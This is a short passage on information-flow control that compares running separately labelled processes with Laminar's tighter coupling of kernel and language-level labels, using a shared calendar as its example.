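An agent can often avoid the problem by using separate processes. One process could run the TACIT code that handles the contract, under a kernel label that it never drops, while another fetches the web page and posts the notice. The kernel's coarse label would then be accurate, and neither layer would need the other to remove it. Laminar's closer connection between the layers is worth the extra trust mainly for programs that constantly switch between different people's data, such as a shared calendar that compares private appointments and publishes only the free times.
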